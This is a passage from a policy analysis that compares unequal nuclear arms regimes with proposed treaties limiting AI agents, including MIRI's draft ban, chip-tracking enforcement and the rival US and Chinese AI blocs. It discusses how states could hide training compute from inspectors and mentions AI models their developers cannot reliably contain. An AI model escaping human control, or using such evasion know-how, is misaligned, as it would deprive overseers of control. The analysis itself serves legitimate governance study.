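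What happens when the treaty expires therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. If everyone were then free to build agents, the holders could threaten to let the treaty lapse, since they would start with a lead. If the holders instead had to shut down their agents, they would need to persuade the excluded states to renew their privilege. But the holders would be the hardest parties to bind to a shutdown requirement, because they would still have their agents when it took effect.

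## How exclusion leads to grievance and withdrawal

Excluded states can turn against a treaty while it is still in force. The trouble usually starts when they come to believe that the privileged states have broken a promise made in return for their rank. They then see the privileged states make exceptions for their friends, and some of them eventually defy the rules, leave, or set up a rival institution. The NPT has gone through all these stages and still has 191 parties, so an unequal regime can keep most of its members even after losing a great deal of goodwill.

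### A promise without a deadline

The disarmament duty in Article VI of the NPT began as a compromise. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *THE NPT AT 50*, describes how India and Sweden wanted to link the treaty to measures such as a freeze on weapons production, while Romania wanted the nuclear states to commit to specific steps. The United States and the Soviet Union refused. Mexico then proposed a duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith", and the superpowers accepted it. The article sets no deadline, assigns nobody to check progress and has no penalty for failure. Argentina's ambassador called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed".

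The loose wording lets both sides claim to be right. By 2018, the world's stock of nuclear weapons had fallen about 85% from its Cold War peak of roughly 64,000, and American officials have cited such cuts as proof that the United States is complying. But the nuclear states were also modernising the weapons they kept. Jeffrey Knopf, in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), explains that states without nuclear weapons care less about the number of weapons than about signs that the nuclear states mean to keep some forever.

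In 1996, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons at the request of the UN General Assembly. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate on disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. That is a stronger duty than the text of Article VI suggests, but nobody could enforce it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the court dismissed those three cases in 2016 without deciding whether the states had broken their duty.

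The holders of AI agents could make promises that are easier to check, such as a specific amount of computing power by a specific date. The NPT has a vague promise because vague promises are easier to sign, but they leave the two sides arguing for decades about whether anyone has kept them.

### What the excluded states got in 1995

When the NPT's first 25-year term ended, the nuclear states wanted to make the treaty permanent. The other states agreed in return for a statement of principles and a resolution on the Middle East. According to Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the statement specified for the first time that the goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons, not just to negotiate. The resolution called on every state in the region to join the treaty, which meant Israel above all. Without it, Arab states would have insisted on a vote on the extension.

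In 1995 the excluded states agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in exchange for promises of later action. China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the extension, and France resumed testing in September. In 2000 the nuclear states agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but at the next conference the United States and others refused to acknowledge them, and Israel has never joined the treaty.

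Tannenwald argues that the NPT was supposed to lead to a disarmed world but has instead become a way of managing the existing order for the benefit of the nuclear powers. The treaty has an agency to watch for new weapons programmes, and the Security Council to respond to them, but no equivalent mechanism for disarmament. The excluded states regularly propose such a mechanism, and the nuclear states reject it.

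### India's tests

India refused to join the NPT in 1968 and tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He complained that the nuclear states showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament, and that they approved of the bomb for themselves while preaching to everyone else about doing without it. On security, he noted that India lay between Pakistan and a rising China, and asked why nuclear deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West.

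The two arguments are hard to separate. In a memoir published by Brookings, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, traces the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes them to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a strong public desire for international recognition. The governing party had also long favoured the bomb.

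The disappointments of the 1990s may have affected when India tested nuclear weapons, but they can't have created its interest in them, since it had exploded its first device in 1974. The NPT became permanent in 1995, and the 1996 test-ban treaty could not take effect until 44 listed states, including India, ratified it. Indian leaders could reasonably fear that their chance to test was running out. An AI regime that kept tightening could likewise lead a capable state outside it to act sooner, even if that state had been content to wait.

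### Exceptions for friends

The main nuclear exporters coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India from its ban on selling to countries that didn't accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to testing.

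The exemption gave India the civilian nuclear trade that other states had gained by renouncing nuclear weapons, and let it keep its weapons, which showed other governments that a state can benefit from staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters could say that the exemption put more reactors under inspection, and that India had not helped other countries to get the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Tannenwald writes that excluded states see favouritism towards India and Israel, which never signed the treaty, while Iran, a member, is treated harshly for attempting much the same thing.

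Allies of the holders can feel cheated too. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the United States has pressed some countries to buy fuel from abroad. The United Arab Emirates promised never to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. South Korea, an American ally, wanted to do both, and its leaders thought it deeply unfair that Washington allowed Japan to do so but not them. Argentina's president reopened an enrichment plant, calling enrichment a right that the country "should never have renounced". At least 18 countries already enriched uranium, so the new restriction looked to the rest like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge".

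A two-tier AI regime would probably face the same dispute over services. If excluded states used AI services to design chips or train their own models, the holders would want to restrict those uses. They might have a good safety reason, as there is for restricting uranium enrichment, but the excluded states would lose some of the services they had accepted in exchange for their exclusion.

### North Korea's exit and Iran's threat

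North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and is the only state to have left. The treaty requires a state to give the UN Security Council three months' notice before withdrawing. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the three months ended, so in January 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Unequal rules probably had little to do with this decision. North Korea said it was leaving because the United States threatened it, and it had been working secretly on nuclear weapons while still a member. Its exit mainly showed how little the treaty could do to a state that left. The Security Council could have acted if it saw a threat to peace, but Kutchesfahani doubts that anything less than further sanctions, and perhaps war, would have stopped the programme.

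A three-month notice period would be very short for AI. OpenAI took about that long to put on general sale a model comparable to Anthropic's restricted one. A departing state that kept its chips and engineers might finish a powerful agent before its notice ran out. The treaty could require the state to return any chips it had received as a member, but someone would have to enforce that by collecting them.

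Iran may be the next country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards, and began a second war against Iran in February 2026. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in Iranian society and among its leaders. On 23 November, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti quoted a senior Iranian member of parliament as saying that several bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the authorities.

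Iran's case is weakened because the IAEA's board had found the country in breach of its inspection agreement. Its threat to leave the treaty is also a bargaining tool. But its complaint would appeal to excluded states in an AI regime. Iran had accepted inspections, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed the inspected sites anyway. If AI enforcers disabled a member's declared data centre on disputed evidence, other members might decide that openness had made them easier targets.

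### Japan and the naval ratios

In 1922, Japan signed a treaty in Washington that allowed it a smaller battleship fleet than the United States and Britain. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan's navy wanted heavy cruisers equal to 70% of the American total and got about 60%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the terms. A nationalist then shot him, and he died the following year. In 1934, Japan demanded equal limits, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired two years later.

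The ratios probably helped Japan, because the United States had a far larger economy and could have built many more ships than the treaty allowed. In 1940, with the limits gone, Congress approved an expansion of the navy by about 70%. Japanese admirals who supported the treaty had warned of such a shipbuilding race, but their opponents could point to Japan's lower ratio, which everyone understood.

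Japan had strategic motives as well as resentment. Its planners thought that a fleet 70% as strong as the American fleet could defeat it after it had crossed the Pacific, but that a fleet 60% as strong could not. Japan's army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations after the League condemned the seizure. A government already set on expansion would have found even equal limits inconvenient.

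Still, the case shows that the earlier calculation of when a state would accept a lower rank in return for AI services left out the government's loss of support at home. In that example, joining was worth 60 and refusing 40. If a humiliating rank also lost the government domestic support worth 25, joining would be worth only 35 to it, and it would refuse a deal that was good for the country. The holders could reduce this loss while giving up little, by avoiding public rankings and giving the excluded states real votes on how the regime is run.

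### Three failed conferences in a row

Members review the NPT roughly every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They have often failed, but 2026 was the first time they failed at three reviews in a row.

| Conference | Final document on the review? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | |
| 1990 | No | A test ban |
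| 1995 | No, though members extended the treaty | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | The agenda and earlier disarmament promises |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

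The immediate cause was therefore a war, not the inequality of the treaty. But the five nuclear states had already weakened the text by working together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, even as they quarrelled over testing, Ukraine and each other's arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions from the first draft, which included the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. That last principle expresses nearly all of the excluded states' complaint.

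Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) expects many of the excluded states to decide that the five recognized nuclear powers now care only about keeping nuclear weapons from others. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain whatever the five did. The excluded states won one fight, when a large majority stopped the United States from removing support for the test-ban treaty. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) concludes that members still support the NPT in words but have done too little to carry it out.

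In 2017, 122 excluded states created an alternative by voting for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. It has not replaced the NPT, because its supporters generally stayed in the NPT too. Excluded states can use a rival institution to protest the existing one from within, as well as to leave it.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

The record on preventing new nuclear states is much better than on disarmament. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and nine have them now. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no state has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq came close, since investigators found in 1991 that it had a complete bomb design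 and might have been less than a year from a test.

The treaty also gained members while the complaints grew. China and France, which had objected to Article VI, joined in 1992. Argentina, whose ambassador had mocked the treaty, joined in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998.

But Kennedy's warning may have been wrong, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Other causes also kept states from building the bomb, and the treaty often worked through them.

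| Cause | Example | What the treaty contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances | West Germany and Japan had American protection | Inspections reassured their neighbours |
| Pressure | The United States made South Korea drop a programme in the 1970s | Joining gave South Korea a formal way to commit itself |
| Cost and limited need | Sweden abandoned a programme in the 1960s | Other states' promises reduced the need for a bomb |
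| Politics at home | South Africa gave up its weapons as apartheid ended | Joining helped it regain acceptance abroad |
| Force | Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 | Little, since inspectors had largely missed the site |

An AI regime would have only some of these supports. Allies might accept protection instead of having their own agents, as they did with nuclear weapons. High costs and limited need would do less to sustain the regime, because training keeps getting cheaper and agents have many civilian uses.

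### Measuring the treaty's effect

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 statistical studies that tried to isolate the treaty's effect. Six linked membership to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

The main difficulty is that states choose whether to join. Suppose 80 out of 100 states have no interest in the bomb, and all of them join. The other 20 are interested, and half of them join. If the treaty has no effect, half of the interested states start a programme whether they are members or not. Five of the 90 members start one, or about 6%, compared with five of the ten non-members, or 50%. The treaty would appear to reduce the rate by almost nine-tenths.

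In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each state was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, based on its other characteristics, and compared members with similar non-members. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. If those rates held steady for 20 years, about 20% of the members and 75% of the non-members would pursue them at some point. CSIS considers this strong evidence but not proof, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide the information that the comparison needs.

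The treaty has therefore probably prevented some weapons programmes, though nobody can say how many. Its supporters can fairly argue that unequal rules are better than none, but that does not show that an equal rule would have worked worse.

### Whether unfairness makes states defect

A state might respond to unfair rules by building the forbidden weapon, or it might keep its own promise not to build one but stop helping to enforce other states' promises. The evidence is weak for the first response and somewhat better for the second.

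Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with other states' behaviour. He found no relationship between arsenal size and whether states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on the subject in the UN Security Council. He concludes that security, economics and politics drive these decisions.

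This counts against the idea that smaller arsenals persuade others to abstain. It is less informative about unfairness, because arsenal size is a crude measure of whether the nuclear states are keeping their promise. If Knopf is right that other governments judge intentions, they could stay angry even as the number of warheads fell. Security Council votes also cover only 15 members at a time, and five of those are the nuclear states.

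Knopf expects the stronger effect on enforcement. Psychological research shows that people react emotionally to unequal treatment and broken bargains, sometimes against their own interests. A government might therefore refuse to tighten the rules even though it doesn't want its neighbours to get the bomb. Brazil, for example, ruled out new restrictions under the NPT in its 2008 defence strategy until the nuclear states had made progress on disarmament. At one review conference, non-aligned states also rejected tougher inspections. But Knopf thinks the overall effect of progress on disarmament would be modest, and well over 100 states have accepted the tougher inspections anyway.

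Tannenwald says that states with no interest in nuclear weapons also complain about fairness, in reply to critics who dismiss such complaints as a cynical excuse for seeking the bomb. This is good evidence that the complaints are sincere, and it is also evidence that sincere resentment rarely makes a state build a bomb.

People in non-nuclear countries are more divided about going without nuclear weapons than the treaty's membership suggests. GlobeScan's *Global Attitudes toward Nuclear Weapons* found that 36% of people in 27 such countries supported their own country developing nuclear weapons, and 37% opposed it. The poll doesn't show that a sense of unfairness is the reason for this support, since people who fear a neighbour or doubt an ally would give the same answer.

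Lost cooperation could do more damage to an AI regime than to the NPT, because AI inspectors would depend heavily on other governments to trace chips. Suppose countries that host 10% of a million registered chips decide that the states allowed to keep agents have cheated them, and stop sharing records. Inspectors would lose track of 100,000 chips, enough to run 12,500 agents at eight chips each. Someone else could exploit that gap even if none of those countries built or wanted an agent.

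### Rival AI blocs in 2026

In 2026, governments reacted to unequal access to AI before any treaty on agents existed. The United States had launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI infrastructure, in December 2025. In June 2026, days after the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. As the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new global organisation for AI cooperation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (Stan, 2026).

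China founded that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai the next month with 29 countries. García-Herrero (2026) writes in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that it is aimed at the developing world. She argues that the two blocs can't separate completely because governments can cut off the supply of hardware but not of software.

Chan and Tang (2026), in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, report that Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign up as a founder of the Chinese-led body. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that "everyone is hedging." Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and growing investment from China.

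Indonesia has joined the Chinese body, and Singapore is considering joining it. Indonesia wants to be part of both blocs. Saudi Arabia has a deal for Nvidia's chips, and a Saudi company has built a platform on a Chinese open model. The US State Department objects to such arrangements, saying that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives with "a competing vision".

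China's diplomats try to turn exclusion into a grievance. They accuse the United States of seeking a monopoly, and the Chinese embassy in Washington told Chan and Tang that AI "should not be owned by major countries". China is itself a major country, but this position suits it because it is behind in the best models. China has also paid for influence with grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

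Many users of Chinese AI seem to have more practical motives. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, writes that African developers are choosing what China offers rather than siding with China. A Ugandan team built a language model on Alibaba's Qwen, then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because it needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Developers have made more than 150,000 variants of Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. These numbers could change if American companies released better open models, so they are poor evidence of political anger.

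### Which steps have appeared so far

The table compares the nuclear sequence with events in AI up to November 2026.

| Step | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A binding promise to excluded states | Peaceful technology and disarmament talks, 1968 | None |
| A belief that the promise is broken | Widespread, especially after 1995 | Partial, after foreign users lost access in June |
| Exceptions for friends | India in 2008, and tolerance of Israel | Selected organisations in June, and talk of trusted partners |
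| Open defiance | India's tests in 1998 | None, since no treaty forbids agents |
| Exit | North Korea in 2003 | None, since there is no regime to leave |
| A rival institution | The ban treaty, 2017 | China's organisation, July 2026 |

In AI, exceptions for friends and a rival institution have appeared without a treaty like the one that preceded them in the nuclear case. Some companies have evaded American export controls, but those are one country's rules, so evading them does not break a shared promise. China launched its rival organisation seven months after Pax Silica, whereas non-nuclear states adopted the ban treaty 47 years after the NPT took effect.

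The two rivals also have different founders. States without nuclear weapons wrote the ban treaty, whereas China, a likely member of an enforcer tier, started the AI organisation. During the Cold War, the superpowers worked together to keep nuclear weapons from their own allies. In 2026, the United States and China are competing for partners, which gives a country like Kazakhstan some bargaining power and another partner to turn to.

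If the two powers agreed to enforce a ban on everyone else's agents, most of that bargaining power would disappear. Countries that had been able to hedge between them would get the same offer from both, and China would have to explain to the partners it had recruited with talk of openness why it was now enforcing the ban.

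## Universal bans as the alternative

A universal ban would bar every state and company, including those that lead the field, from having powerful AI agents. People could still use AI services. Inspectors would check American and Chinese data centres as closely as Brazilian ones, and governments would respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage or bombing, but not with agents of their own. This would remove the dangers posed by authorised agents.

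A universal ban would lack two things that an enforcer tier offers. If somebody built a rogue agent anyway, nobody would have an agent ready to fight it. The leading countries would also get no special right to the technology in return for joining, although they would be giving up the most. Scher and colleagues, who wrote one of the most detailed drafts of such a ban, concede that the United States would lose its technological lead and the world would lose some useful AI.

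### Three weapons bans

Three treaties forbid a whole class of weapons to every member on equal terms.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 | 2021 |
| Scope | Developing, making and stockpiling | Developing, making, stockpiling and using | Developing, testing, possessing, hosting, using and threatening to use |
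| Inspection | None | Routine visits to declared sites, and challenge inspections elsewhere | Existing IAEA inspections, plus oversight of any state that disarms |
| Members | Nearly every state | 193 parties | More than 70 states, none with nuclear weapons |
| Main breaches | A huge Soviet programme | Syrian attacks; Western governments also accuse Russia | None known |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent, because it made great powers destroy weapons they already had. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under international inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and no country has a veto.

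No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. The other members eventually suspended its voting rights. The ban survived because each breach, however terrible for its victims, did limited damage to everyone else. An AI ban might not survive its first serious breach, so Scher and colleagues insist that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

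The Biological Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member but has almost no means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in their paper on the international governance of AI, explain that governments accepted a treaty without inspections because they thought verification was impossible and did not see violations as a critical threat. Neither the United States nor China could treat a secret AI agent as so minor a threat.

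The nuclear ban has the broadest terms of the three, but it binds only states that had no nuclear weapons when they joined. Excluded states wrote it partly in protest at the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the major powers have also stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. An AI ban with 150 members would do little if the United States and China did not join.

### The MIRI draft agreement

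Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Their draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, but does not ban agents by name. The limit would make it very hard to build agents much stronger than today's.

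| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ calculations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Any other training above 10²² | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Before a monitored training run, a developer would have to submit the code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

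The chip rule is meant to make secret training impractically slow. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to move their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they take about a week to do 10²² calculations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat could get around this by linking many small groups of chips over the internet, so the draft also forbids research into that kind of training.

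The research restrictions go further, covering better ways of training general-purpose models, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring feasible. They admit that a handful of people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, assumes that countries won't trust each other to police their own researchers.

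A government accused of cheating would first have five days to explain itself. The agreement's governing council could then order an inspection within 24 hours, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions", which include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

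A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be a target afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers four months' notice. Finke worries that members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts catching up, and the fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months.

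Unlike the weapons bans, the draft is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues would lift the limits once researchers had spent several years building a record of solving problems in controlling AI. They think this could take decades. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. He suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

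### Models that already exist

The MIRI draft would stop most large-scale training but let people keep using older models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. They did not think those models were dangerous enough to need strict controls on their use.

That assumption now looks wrong. By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing unreleased models that they could not reliably contain. If governments signed the draft now, its limits would apply equally to everyone from that day, but those companies could keep their models while everyone else was barred from catching up. The NPT's cut-off date similarly preserved the advantage of states that already had nuclear weapons.

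Chemical weapons inspectors dealt with existing stocks by watching them burn, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model can't be sure that nobody kept a copy. Controlling the chips would help, because a hidden copy is of limited use without hardware to run it. But inspectors would then have to monitor which models the chips were running, as well as whether they were training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring could require much more invasive inspections and might even become impossible.

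Some American legislators want to destroy such models. Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would apply to every "person or entity", punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It defines superintelligence far more broadly than MIRI does, including AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which the leading models may already do.

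*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain. National laws could show that a government is serious, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Sanders and Casar would therefore also make it American policy to seek international agreements.

### Equal limits and unequal votes

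The draft's limits apply to American and Chinese laboratories as strictly as to anyone else's, but its system of government gives those two countries more power than other members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other nations would join later. The two countries would form the first Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. They could amend the agreement without a vote by the other members, who could only make recommendations. They would also receive all the information the technical body collected.

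The Council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. This reverses the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The two powers would still have spies, satellites and inspectors to watch each other. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia would have to trust that either the United States or China would object if the other cheated.

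A ban can also involve more decision-makers, as it does in an earlier version. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published online to accompany a book by two MIRI researchers, proposes a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats and the other ten are elected, but nobody has a veto. A simple majority can order an inspection, and a conference with one vote for each country sets overall policy. Scher and colleagues give the later version fewer decision-makers so that it can adapt quickly, and because they think no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers.

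Both versions deny AI chips to countries that stay outside. An enforcer tier would deny agents even to countries that joined and obeyed every rule, whereas the MIRI draft would let any country join and use chips on the same terms as the United States. Denying chips to outsiders still puts heavy pressure on governments that dislike the terms, since few could run a modern economy without the chips.

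### Three kinds of privilege

The main objection to a universal ban is that enforcing equal rules still depends on states with unequal power. The United States could bomb a forbidden data centre in Kenya, but Kenya could not do the same to one in Virginia. If strong states have to police weak ones anyway, a ban may look like a two-tier regime despite its equal rules.

The objection runs together three kinds of privilege: holding the technology, making the decisions and using force.

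| Regime | Who may hold the technology | Who has a special say | Who could use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Five states | The same five, over amendments | Mainly the great powers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody | Nobody | Mainly the great powers |
| MIRI draft | Nobody may train new models above the limits | The United States and China | Any member in law, the great powers in practice |
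| Enforcer tier for AI agents | Approved holders | Usually the holders | The holders, with their agents |

A universal ban leaves existing military inequality unchanged. An enforcer tier would add to it by giving the countries with the strongest armies sole possession of the strongest agents. Those agents would also be more dangerous than a weapon like a bomber, because they could copy themselves and help their owners read a parliament's email. The great powers' privileges in decision-making are easier to remove than their military advantage, as MIRI's earlier version shows, although they might refuse to sign without those privileges.

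The objection is much stronger when the violator is a great power. The United States and China are each the only country that could put serious pressure on the other. If neither could switch off the other's hardware, Finke expects that they would keep to an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Scher and colleagues mention a more forceful option, in which each country installs kill switches in the other's chip clusters. This would divide enforcement power more evenly, at least between those two, but either could also use its switches to cripple the other's economy in an unrelated crisis.

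The right to attack could also be abused. Under the draft, a member could strike on "credible evidence" that a country was building a superintelligence, even if that country had never signed. The Council would review the attack, but an attacker on the Council could veto any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments read the Charter more narrowly, as allowing self-defence only against an armed attack. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, elsewhere describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals, which is probably more accurate than calling it a community of equals.

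### Whether ordinary means could enforce a ban

Once governments know where a project is, they can stop it by cutting off its chips, bribing its engineers, sabotaging its software or destroying its building. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could enforce its agreement even if some countries refused to join. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons programs have had mixed results. A computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but years of sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

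Finding a hidden project is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well satellites and other methods would work as forbidden sites get smaller. One classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines the paper's findings with the time each site would need to do the 10²⁴ calculations in the MIRI limit at full speed. Real training runs would take longer.

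| Chips at a hidden site | What gives it away from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too big for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 12 days |
| 100 | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing | 2 years |

A site small enough to hide from satellites could therefore break the limit within weeks. A higher limit would be much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. But a limit that high would also let every member train much stronger AI.

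The ban would have to rely mainly on counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible for new chips, because few companies make them. Existing chips are harder to count. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips. Over time, these chips would wear out or become outdated, so inspectors would have fewer to find, provided no new ones leaked.

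A ban would also become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At first, the country behind would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the paused leader. After two years, it would need less than six months if both countries kept adding computing power during the pause. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so it would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

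These figures depend on assumptions about what each country values, but they suggest a problem for a ban that might have to last for decades. Governments could plausibly address it in two ways. They could limit the production of chips, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes, because growth in computing power shortens the warning. They could also respond faster. Gan assumes that a country which catches its rival cheating restarts its own AI development, which takes months to bring any benefit. A government could cut the power to a data centre in minutes, unless the data centre was in a nuclear-armed country prepared to defend it.

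An enforcer tier would have to find hidden sites too, even if its agents were better at searching.

### Whether AI services are a good enough substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked at arms-control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

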